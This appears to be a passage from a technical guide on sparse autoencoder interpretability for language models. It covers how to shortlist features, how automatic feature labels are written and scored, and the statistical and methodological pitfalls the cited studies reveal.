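Any score needs a random baseline. Korznikov and colleagues advise anyone proposing a new design to train all three of their partly random SAEs on the same data, with several seeds if possible, and to report the gap on each measure separately. At their settings, each SAE takes about 12 hours to train on an A100 GPU. Someone using a public SAE can run a check that takes less compute by replacing its encoder weights with random ones and adjusting the thresholds until L0 matches. They must also repeat the search for the best feature on this random version, because picking the best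 of 65,000 features produces a respectable score by luck. Individual coordinates of the residual stream are a second baseline and need no training.

Finally, the researcher should check whether the main finding holds in a second SAE that differs in only one setting, preferably the seed, otherwise the L0 or width. If the finding appears in only one of the two SAEs, it may be a property of that SAE rather than of the language model.

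## Narrowing hundreds of thousands of features to a shortlist

After choosing an SAE for each layer, a researcher has to find the few features that matter for their question. With 16,384 features on each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, there are 425,984 candidates. Examining each one for a minute would take more than three years of full-time work. Researchers therefore apply a series of filters, starting with those that need little computation, though every filter also discards some features worth keeping.

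### Chance findings

Suppose a researcher collects 100 prompts that show some behaviour and 100 that don't, tests each of 425,984 features for a difference between the two groups, and keeps those with a p-value below 0.001. Even if no feature has anything to do with the behaviour, about 426 will pass by chance. Someone reading the labels of those 426 features will probably find a few that seem to fit the behaviour.

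The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, the threshold becomes

$$\frac{0.05}{425{,}984} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-7}$$

This removes nearly all chance findings, but it also removes many real features that fire rarely. By Fisher's exact test, a feature that never fires on the 100 unrelated prompts must fire on at least 23 of the relevant ones to pass. If it fires on only 10, its p-value is about 0.0015, which fails even the original threshold.

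Testing on held-out prompts misses fewer real features than correcting for every feature in the dictionary. The researcher splits the prompts in two, uses one half to pick the 50 most promising features, and tests only those 50 on the other half. The corrected threshold is then 0.05/50 = 0.001, which is thousands of times less strict. The second half also gives a fairer estimate of each difference, because chance usually inflates the differences of the top-ranked features in the first half.

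*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on two small Pythia models. It used 60% of the text to train the SAEs, 20% to select features and 20% to judge them. An early ranking by how often features fire returned features that are nearly always on, with "the" as their top token. In another, the 12 features that looked most selective had top tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few to test. The researchers then required at least 60 occurrences before scoring a concept.

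*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tries to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected features. For each feature, the method generates a fake copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link to the task. A classifier then learns from the originals and copies together, and a feature passes if its weight exceeds its copy's by a wide enough margin. The number of copies that outweigh their originals by the same margin shows how many features would pass by luck. With a target rate of 10%, 129 of 512 features from an SAE for Pythia-70M passed when the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

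Failing this test doesn't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The classifier has an L1 penalty, which tends to give weight to one of several overlapping features and little or none to the rest. The 512 candidates were also the features with the highest average strength out of 32,768, so the test left out most rare features. The fake copies were also generated as if feature strengths followed a bell curve, although most features are at zero most of the time.

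### Dead and very frequent features

Researchers usually start by removing dead features, but which features count as dead depends on the firing rate chosen as a threshold and the text sampled. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives a typical threshold of 10⁻⁴, or one token in 10,000. For the original Gemma Scope, Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, uses a sample of 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, about 4.7 million tokens in all. A feature could fire 400 times in that sample and still fall below the threshold. Even with a threshold of zero, a feature that fires once in 10 million tokens has a 62% chance of never firing in the sample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that "dead" features still fired occasionally on their artificial data. When looking for a rare concept, it is safer to run the apparently dead features on text about that concept before discarding them.

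If a large share of the features in a language model's SAE are dead, the SAE was probably trained poorly. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports dead-feature rates from under 5% to over 95% across language, vision and biology models, but every language model tested had at least one SAE with no dead features.

Many researchers discard dense features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, because the passages on which they fire have no obvious theme. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features are accidents of training. They took an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense features from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features. Removing the directions of the same number of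 ordinary features did not have this effect, so the dense features seem to reflect something in the language model itself.

Most features that fire on over 30% of tokens have a partner with nearly opposite weights. Feature strengths can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions. Some dense features track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words. One pair on layer 25 tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token. A fifth of the dense features on that layer, 21 in all, raise or lower the probability of tokens that begin with a particular letter.

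Some dense features appear to change their meaning from text to text, so a single label can't describe them. In one article, one pair on layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense features and suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures. Removing dense features is therefore reasonable when searching for a topic, but not when studying position, grammar or confidence.

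### Searching the labels

Text search is the quickest way to cut the list from hundreds of thousands to dozens. Neuronpedia, built by Johnny Lin, has a page for each feature in many public SAEs. Each page shows passages on which the feature fires and a label that a language model wrote from such passages. Visitors can search the labels, check whether a feature fires on their own text, and use the feature to steer the model.

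*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a research tool that builds on this data. The paper names three difficulties for someone with a concept in mind: which SAE to use, which of its features to look at, and whether to trust the match. To help the user choose an SAE, the tool converts the query and all the labels into vectors with an OpenAI embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. It then finds the 10, 100 and 1,000 labels closest to the query across all SAEs. At each cutoff, it ranks the SAEs by how many of those labels belong to them, and it recommends the SAE with the best average rank.

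Here is an invented case with only three SAEs:

| SAE | Labels in the top 10 | Labels in the top 100 | Labels in the top 1,000 | Ranks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 5 | 45 | 340 | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 |
| Layer 11 | 3 | 35 | 360 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 |
| Layer 20 | 2 | 20 | 300 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |

Layer 4 ranks first. Averaging prevents a few lucky matches from deciding the result, but ranks don't reflect margins, so a lead of 360 to 340 counts as much as a lead of 5 to 3. The method also favours SAEs that have split a concept into many features. An SAE with 20 narrow plant features supplies 20 matching labels, compared with one label from an SAE that has a single reliable plant feature.

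*ConceptViz* addresses the second difficulty with a map of the chosen SAE's features, arranged by the meaning of their labels and grouped into clusters with keywords. It addresses the third by plotting how strongly the feature fires on each sample passage against how closely the passage matches the label. If the feature fires strongly on a passage that doesn't fit the label, that is a sign that the label is wrong or incomplete. Users can then try their own text and steer the model.

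Li and colleagues demonstrate this with a user who searched for "plant". The tool suggested a longer query, "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture", which matched more labels, perhaps partly because its wording resembled theirs. The user chose layer 4 and found feature 983, labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". One passage in the plot activated the feature strongly but matched the label poorly, because it used "plant" to mean a factory. The user concluded that the feature mainly recognises the word "plant", with some association with botany.

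The user also steered the model on a prompt about a beautiful garden, and raising the feature's strength produced more botanical words. This doesn't settle which meaning the feature has, because a prompt about a garden already makes botanical words likely. A prompt about an industrial town would have been a better test.

A second demonstration shows that features with similar labels can respond to different things. Two features on layer 11 both fired on names such as Superman and Batman. One seemed to respond to heroes in general. The other also fired on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, so the user decided it represented entertainment franchises.

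Errors in the labels affect any ranking built on them. The factory passage turned up only because the search had already found feature 983. If a feature's label is wrong or vague, the search may never return it, and the user won't know that anything is missing. The next section covers how language models write these labels and how researchers score them.

The same problem affects *SAE Semantic Explorer*, a tool for searching many concepts at once, presented in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It takes a list of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday objects in 53 categories, and retrieves every feature whose label has a similarity above 0.5 to one of them. A search for "fox" returned features about Fox News across successive layers. The tool draws a network of similar features beside the usual two-dimensional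 map, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two can place similar features far apart. Yan and colleagues say that the results depend heavily on label quality, and they did not test the tool with users.

### Contrasting two sets of prompts

A researcher can avoid labels by comparing how features fire on text with and without the concept. A common score is Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the spread:

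$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\,+} - \bar{a}_i^{\,-}}{s_i}$$

Here $\bar{a}_i^{\,+}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{\,-}$ are feature $i$'s average strengths on the two sets, and $s_i$ is the pooled standard deviation of its strengths. The researcher usually takes a feature's strength on a text to be its highest strength on any token.

The top features may respond to something that merely accompanies the concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, compared step-by-step reasoning with ordinary text and took the 100 features with the highest $d$. They then inserted into ordinary text a few of the tokens that each feature responds to most strongly. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this was enough to activate 45–90% of these features. Words such as "wait" are common in written reasoning, so a feature for "wait" separates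 the two sets very well. A held-out set wouldn't reveal the mistake because its reasoning texts contain the same words.

Ma and colleagues argue that sparsity makes such mistakes more likely. Suppose the feature directions are at right angles, and an L1 penalty lowers every strength by 0.15, setting those below 0.15 to zero. If the word "wait" contributes 1.0 along one direction, its feature keeps a strength of 0.85. The rest of the reasoning might contribute a vector of the same length, but spread evenly over 100 directions, it adds only 0.1 to each, and the penalty removes all of it. A better contrast would include reasoning without the telltale words and ordinary text with them.

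Contrasting two sets of prompts also discards features that the model needs for both. If every prompt is a maths problem, a feature for maths scores near zero even if the model can't answer without it.

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) removes noisy features, trains a sparse probe with an L1 penalty on the 16 to 256 features that differ most between classes, and ranks those features by their weights in the probe. The penalty shortens the list but can drop near-duplicates, which are sometimes useful. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering, and adding split features with similar directions can improve the set.

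When the model is a classifier, a researcher can contrast its successes with its mistakes. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool for this called SAEfarer. Its example is a model that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, with an SAE of 6,144 features. SAEfarer counts the articles on which each feature fires, for every combination of true and predicted topic. The user can then rank features by, for example, the share of these articles that are about technology but the model classified as business. Other settings rank features by all errors, or by all predictions of one topic.

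Chance findings are a risk here too, since some features fire on very few articles. Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of articles and 1,000 features each fire on four unrelated articles. About 14 of these features will have an error rate of 50% or more by chance. SAEfarer shows how often each feature fires, which helps a careful user notice when a high error rate is based on only a few articles.

Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking shows only correlation and that it counts an article with a weak activation as much as one with a strong activation. One feature activated most strongly on the Space Shuttle, but it also activated weakly on a sentence about someone who "shuttled" between places.

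### Attribution to an output

A feature can activate on the relevant text without affecting the model's answer. Suppose two features always activate with the same strength, but the model uses only the second. A statistical test on natural text can't distinguish them, but steering with the first doesn't change the answer.

Attribution estimates the effect from the model's own gradients. Let $F$ be the log-probability of the answer. Its gradient at token $t$, written $\nabla_t F$, shows how $F$ responds to a small change in the activation there. Ablating feature $i$ removes $f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)\,\mathbf{d}_i$ from each activation, so the estimated effect is

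$$\alpha_i = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)\;\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_t F\Big]$$

If a feature fires on one token with a strength of 3, and moving the activation one unit along the feature's direction lowers $F$ by 0.05, then ablating the feature should raise $F$ by about 0.15. One backward pass per prompt, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradients needed to score every feature at that layer.

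*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared attribution with predictions from linear probes on four language models, each with one SAE, using eleven tasks that covered facts, word puzzles and arithmetic. When ablating a feature had any effect, attribution correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the probes.

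The probes did worse than chance partly because they read only the last token and the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probes predicted zero effect for any feature that fires only on earlier tokens. In three of the models, about a third of the features selected by a statistical method had a noticeable attribution but a probe prediction near zero. Probes that averaged over all positions mostly avoided this problem but still overstated the effects.

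The choice of ranking method also changed which features ranked highest. In every comparison, sets of up to ten features chosen by attribution had larger average ablation effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe weights. In one example, Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that the statistical method ranked first barely changed that probability, but ablating the feature it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

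Attribution works best for small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered by as much as a feature's highest observed strength, attribution still predicted the direction of the effect almost every time. At five times that strength, the real effect usually differed from the estimate by more than half. Attribution can also miss a feature when the output has levelled off, because the gradient is then close to zero even if fully ablating the feature would change the output. Features tied to massive activations can distort the ranking, so the filter described earlier should come first.

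### Input features and output features

Steering a model's writing requires features with a clear effect on what it generates. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that these are rarely the features that respond most clearly to the input. They calculated two scores for each feature from the 20 tokens its decoder direction promotes most. They identified these tokens with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to the decoder direction.

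The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that also appear in the list. The output score measures what happens when the researcher strongly raises the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". If $p$ is the probability of the list's best-placed token, $r$ its rank among all tokens, and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, the output score is the increase in

$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

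With a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, the first factor is close to 1 for any token near the top, so the score is close to the probability.

Feature 9508 on layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at moderate strength has no useful effect on the text, and at high strength the model repeats "school", as though continuing from "primary". Feature 8827 on layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produces a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess.

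Among 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, high input scores were common in the first half of the model and high output scores were common in the last third. Features in the layers between usually scored low on both. A few scored high on both, but these often promoted words that commonly accompany the intended word. For instance, a "contact" feature made the model write "lenses".

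Removing features with an output score below 0.01 discarded about 60% of them and nearly doubled the number of intended tokens in the generated text. That test is partly circular, because the same list of tokens defines both the score and success. AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges steered text for concept, fluency and relevance, provides a more independent test. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement there for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B:

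| Layer | Published SAE score | Their own run, no filter | Their own run, output score at least 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

The large improvement is relative to AxBench's published scores. Their own unfiltered run scored much higher than those, perhaps because it used different instructions. Compared with that run, filtering raised the score by 86% on layer 20 and 21% on layer 31. AxBench also pairs each concept with a particular feature, so removing a feature removes its concept from the average. The filtered SAEs were therefore scored on fewer concepts than the supervised methods they were compared with. The filter identifies features that steer well, but it doesn't find a new feature for a concept whose feature steers badly.

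The output score takes about six seconds per feature on an A40 GPU, so scoring all 425,984 features would take about 30 days, while scoring a list of 500 takes 50 minutes. This filter therefore belongs near the end. It suits only steering, because detecting a concept in text requires features that respond to the input, and this filter would discard many of the best ones. A feature that passes every filter still needs the causal tests described in a later section.

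### User studies of the browsing tools

Li and colleagues tested *ConceptViz* with 12 undergraduate and master's students in computer science who had all done some research on language models. After 20 minutes of training, the students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a subject of their choice. They then rated ten statements, such as "It is easy to use the system", on a scale of 1 to 5. Average ratings ranged from 4.33 to 4.67. Some students wanted clearer separation between relevant and irrelevant features on the map, and one noted that steering sometimes took several attempts to produce a useful result.

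Kerrigan and colleagues evaluated SAEfarer with five PhD students who work on interpretability. They met each student for two hours, including 30 minutes with the news classifier. The students rated its usability 79 out of 100 on average, which counts as "good", but they also had complaints. They wanted to read whole articles, because a snippet often wasn't enough to tell whether the model had made a mistake or the article had the wrong topic label. A snippet pasted into the test box could also activate the feature differently without its surrounding text. Most of the students wanted to see every feature that fires on a given text, and three wanted to search for features by token. Some doubted the SAEs themselves, because many features had no clear meaning.

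Such studies are good at finding faults in an interface, but they can't show that a tool leads to better shortlists. Neither had a control group using another tool, such as Neuronpedia, and neither reports how often participants found the right feature or how much time they saved. The *ConceptViz* questionnaire also contained only favourable statements, which people tend to agree with.

A stronger study would randomly assign each person to one of two tools, set tasks with known answers, and record accuracy and time. It would also need more participants, because with six people per tool, even five successes with one tool and two with the other would give a p-value of about 0.24.

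## Labelling features automatically and checking the labels

Auto-interpretation, the method behind most labels on sites such as Neuronpedia, has a language model label a feature from only a few dozen passages. The label is a guess about where else the feature will fire, so researchers score it on passages the labelling model hasn't seen. Scoring catches plainly wrong labels, but a label that is too broad can still get a perfect score.

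### From activations to a label

OpenAI researchers introduced the method in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source version for SAEs and labelled millions of features, mainly from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2024).

They first ran the language model over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature fired. In the Gemma SAEs with about 131,000 features, an average of 15% of features never fired, so they had no examples to base a label on. Using longer passages cut this to 5%, and switching to a dataset closer to the SAEs' training data cut it to 1%.

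Llama 3.1 70B was prompted to briefly describe the pattern in 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, chosen to cover a range of activation strengths. The prompt marked the tokens on which the feature fired and listed the strengths. A feature that depends on something more than 32 tokens back is likely to get a poor label. Prompting the model to reason step by step first hardly changed the scores.

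### Detection, fuzzing, simulation and intervention

A label can be too broad, such as "negative contractions ending in n't" for a feature that fires on "can't" but on no other contraction. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case like this in a transcoder for Qwen3-4B.

In detection scoring, a language model sees the label and a passage, and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage. Here are six invented passages:

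| Passage | Does the feature fire? | Prediction from the label |
|---|---|---|
| I can't find my keys | Yes | Yes |
| They can't agree on a price | Yes | Yes |
| The train leaves at noon | No | No |
| Add two cups of flour | No | No |
| We won't be late | No | Yes |
| She doesn't eat meat | No | Yes |

On the first four passages, the label scores 4 out of 4. If "We won't be late" and "She doesn't eat meat" replace the sentences about the train and the flour, it scores 2 out of 4, no better than chance.

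Fuzzing applies the same idea to single tokens. The scoring model receives a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether they fit the label. In the first passage, it should accept a mark on "can't" and reject one on "keys".

The simulation score, which Cunningham and colleagues used, is the correlation between a feature's predicted and real strengths across all tokens. Suppose "I can't stay but don't worry" splits into eight tokens, with each "'t" as its own token. The feature has a strength of 8 on the first "'t" and 0 elsewhere. A model that follows the label predicts 8 on both and 0 elsewhere, which gives a correlation of about 0.65.

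Intervention scoring tests what the feature does to the language model's output. The model continues a prompt twice, once with steering and once without, and the scoring model estimates how probable the label is given each text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{steered text}) - \log p(\text{label} \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

Comparing features fairly requires steering them at the same strength, because strong steering can make a model repeat one word, an effect that is trivially easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs, and its detection score was only 0.6. More generally, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so a poor label sometimes means that the researcher described what activates the feature instead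 of how it changes the model's output.

### What scoring costs and how well the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues estimated that labelling a million features costs $200. This may be too low, since the passages alone come to 1.28 billion tokens, or about $440 at the price behind their scoring estimates. Scoring costs far more in any case. These are their 2024 estimates for 100,000 features, with 100 passages each:

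| Score | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 3.1 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens in one request | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The one-request version of simulation needs the scoring model's probabilities for the prompt tokens, which closed-model APIs often don't return.

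On 800 labels, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation and 0.73 with detection, but detection and simulation had only 0.44 with each other. People also rated how well 81 labels fitted about 700 passages. Their ratings agreed best with fuzzing (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Comparing the label and the passage with an embedding model takes less compute, but the resulting score reached only 0.32.

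Disagreements between scores can show what is wrong with a label. One feature fired on "is" in phrases like "this is needed because". Its label, roughly "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The label identifies the right tokens, but nearly every English passage contains a verb of this kind, so the label is little help in predicting which passages activate the feature. Another label, for web addresses containing search parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because it doesn't specify which part of the address matters.

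The baseline for detection and fuzzing scores is about 0.5, not zero. Randomly assigned labels had a median score of 0.51 on both, compared with about 0.75 for real labels.

### Agents that test and revise labels

In the methods described so far, the model that writes a label gets no feedback on whether the label works. In several newer systems, an AI agent writes test sentences, measures how strongly the feature activates on them, and uses the results to revise the label.

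*SAGE* starts with four candidate labels and accepts, rejects or refines each one after testing it. Han and colleagues discovered the mistake about "n't" this way, when the feature did not activate on "won't" or "don't". They compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-pass method, using GPT-5 for both. Their main measure, generative accuracy, tests whether new text written from the label activates the feature. SAGE scored higher in all 12 combinations of model and layer, for example 0.67 against 0.12 on layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Predictions of activations on existing text improved much less, from 0.52 to 0.68 on that layer and not at all on layer 11 of Qwen3-4B. The figures for each layer are rough because they come from only ten features.

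*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature whose one-pass label mentioned knowledge and troubleshooting in technology. The paper's agent found that the feature responds mainly to informal French. The paper reports that a revised label ranked first for 64–83% of features, depending on the model that wrote the labels. However, the agent made up to four revisions per feature. With four revisions, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time even if all five labels were equally good, so these win rates are weak evidence of improvement, and the French example is more convincing.

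Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent called DAFI that writes separate labels for what activates a feature and what the feature promotes, plus a third that connects the two. To score the input label, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and near misses that should not. If $A$ is the share of fitting prompts that activate it and $B$ is the share of near misses that don't, the score is

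$$\frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

The "n't" label would score 0.4 if only one in four fitting prompts contained "can't" and the feature stayed inactive on every near miss. On 100 features from Gemma 2 2B, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE 78.3%. Some of this lead probably comes from DAFI using the same score to decide when to revise a label.

Of the features with reliable input and output labels, 70.7% had different input and output meanings. For example, a feature might fire on words about cats and promote words such as "cute". Anyone planning to steer with a feature therefore needs an output label as well.

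DAFI uses about 758,000 tokens per feature, hundreds of times more than a single-pass label. Labelling all 16,384 features of an SAE this way would take over 12 billion tokens, so agents make more sense for a shortlist of features.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to write a label directly from a feature's decoder direction. The model was rewarded when another model could use the label to write text that activated the feature. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia's label was about coding syntax and web development, but text written from that label didn't activate the feature at all. The trained model's label named the programming language Dart, and text written from it activated the feature more strongly than any passage on the feature's Neuronpedia page.

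*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free-text labels with labels written in a small structured language. These labels were shorter and more consistent than free-text ones, and about as accurate.

### Labels from the strongest examples

A labelling model given only the strongest activations usually writes a clear, specific label that leaves out contexts where the feature activates more weakly. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest passages were about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range of strengths also included "buff" and the television character Buffy. The label based on the strongest passages scored 0.74 on detection, while the one based on the whole range scored 0.93.

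Sampling the whole range can also hide a pattern. For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest passages led to a label that scored 0.89. With passages from the whole range, the labelling model wrote a vague label about prepositions and possession, which scored 0.54. Sampling the whole range worked better on average, but both methods are worth trying. If scoring doesn't also cover the whole range, the narrow label will appear better.

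Activating passages also can't show whether a feature fails to fire on text where it should, as happens with feature absorption. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests this by having a language model write passages similar to the activating ones and checking whether the feature fires on them. The method doesn't use a label, so a bad label can't distort the result.

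### The choice of contrast passages

As the "can't" example shows, a detection score depends on which passages are used as examples where the feature doesn't fire. Researchers usually pick these at random. Most features fire on less than 0.1% of text, so a random passage rarely contains even the relevant word, and a label that is far too broad still gets a high score.

EleutherAI, which ran the Paulo study, suggested testing labels on passages that activate a different feature with a similar decoder direction. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) instead looked for sentences similar to the activating ones. They found that these sentences were better at exposing wrong labels, and that automatic labels tend to be too broad.

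Using random text as the contrast may also affect comparisons between features. McDougall and colleagues scored Gemma Scope 2 labels by detection on four layers of Gemma 3 1B and found that labels for features that fire more often scored slightly lower. Frequent features may be harder to describe, but part of the difference could come from the test, because text about a rare topic is easier to tell apart from random text than text containing something common, such as a grammatical pattern.

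Detection and fuzzing also ignore how strongly a feature fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a test with 80 artificial features, each of which fires strongly on one kind of text and moderately on another. Each feature had a correct label and a false one that swapped the two levels. The test measured how often each score was higher for the correct label, counting a tie as half. A score that uses activation strengths beat detection by 42 percentage points and fuzzing by 76. Fuzzing's result must therefore have been 24% or lower, so it gave the false label the higher score more often than the correct one.

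### Different features with the same label

A label can describe a feature accurately without distinguishing it from other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features across 18 layers. On average, knowing a feature's label leaves about as much uncertainty about which feature it is as a choice among seven.

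These numbers probably overstate the problem for a single SAE. The collection combines two language models and many layers, so some repetition is expected, and its most common labels nearly all concern grammatical number or gender. The labels also average only three words. McCann expects automatic labels to repeat at least as often, but did not test any.

Ordinary detection scores don't fall when features share a label, because "plural nouns" may predict each of the 101 features well. McCann proposes comparing a feature with others that often activate on the same text. For each pair, the scoring model sees one passage that activates only the first feature and one that activates only the second, and judges which fits the first feature's label better. A label that fits both equally well scores about 0.5. With eight similar features and four pairs of passages for each, this takes 32 comparisons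 per label, so it is practical only for a shortlist of features.

### Other languages, scripts and wordings

Paulo and colleagues found that scores barely changed when they took their passages from a different collection of text. But both collections were broad, so this doesn't show how well labels would score on an unusual kind of text.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert one into the other letter by letter, so the script can change while the wording and meaning stay the same. Karne took 300 sentences, each in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and added a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence for each version, for a total of 3,600 texts.

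The first part of the study didn't use labels. It measured the overlap between the features active on two texts, as the number they share divided by the number active on either. These are the averages over all layers of Gemma 3 27B:

| What changes between the two texts | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian Latin and Cyrillic) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English original and paraphrase) | 0.63 |
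| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Language, script and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| Everything, including meaning | 0.13 |

Many features therefore respond to something close to meaning. The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1 8B, although the overlaps were lower.

For the second part, which used only Gemma 3 models, Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. The features also had to have Neuronpedia labels that described a topic or meaning. If such a feature tracks its concept, it should also fire on the other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often it failed to in Gemma 3 27B:

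| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

On layer 53, features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English, and Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. Karne suggests that features work best on the languages and scripts most common in the model's training data. Labels from two different language models led to nearly the same ratios.

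The fourfold gap is probably an overestimate. The study included only features that fired on English and Russian, which lowers the miss rates for those languages, as Karne acknowledges. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. Karne also recorded features only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that fired earlier in the Serbian sentence counted as a miss.

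It is also unclear how many of the misses are failures of the label. Karne checked 60 by hand and found that 92% of the labels at least partly fitted the feature's strongest examples, but only 58% of the missed sentences contained the labelled concept even partly. In some cases, the label was already wrong in English. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiating with prisoners.

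The results were also much the same when labels did not have to describe meaning. The study is therefore stronger evidence about features than about labels. Many features that seem to track a concept also depend on language and script, and a label that names only the concept leaves this out.

### When to rely on a public label

A public label is good enough for browsing and building a shortlist, where a mistake wastes a few minutes. The label is one language model's description of what a set of passages has in common. A high score means the label can separate activating passages from mostly unrelated ones. It doesn't show that the model being studied has learned the concept, since Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs score almost as well as trained ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends treating any label as a hypothesis and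 testing it on new positive examples and on negative examples that are hard to tell apart from them.

Relabelling a feature is worthwhile when a conclusion depends on it, or when the researcher's text differs in language, subject or format from the text used to write the label. It also helps when the label is vague or came from a weak model. He and colleagues compared Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o mini, with new ones from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, generative accuracy rose from 21–34% to 39–56%. For Gemma 2 27B the gains were small, and on one layer GPT-5's labels scored slightly lower than the defaults.

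*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes a procedure that avoids several of the problems above. The labelling model receives up to ten of the passages that activate the feature most strongly and five from each quarter of the feature's activation range. Scoring uses passages from separate articles: up to 50 that activate the feature, 50 random ones that don't, and up to 50 that don't but do activate a feature with a similar decoder direction. Two language models each write labels and score the other's. A researcher studying a particular domain should take the articles for both labelling and scoring from that domain.

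It is also important to save the label's text, the name of the model that wrote it and the date, because Neuronpedia can replace its labels and a later reader may find a different one on the same feature. Karne found that these labels carry no version number or date.

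## Matching features between autoencoders

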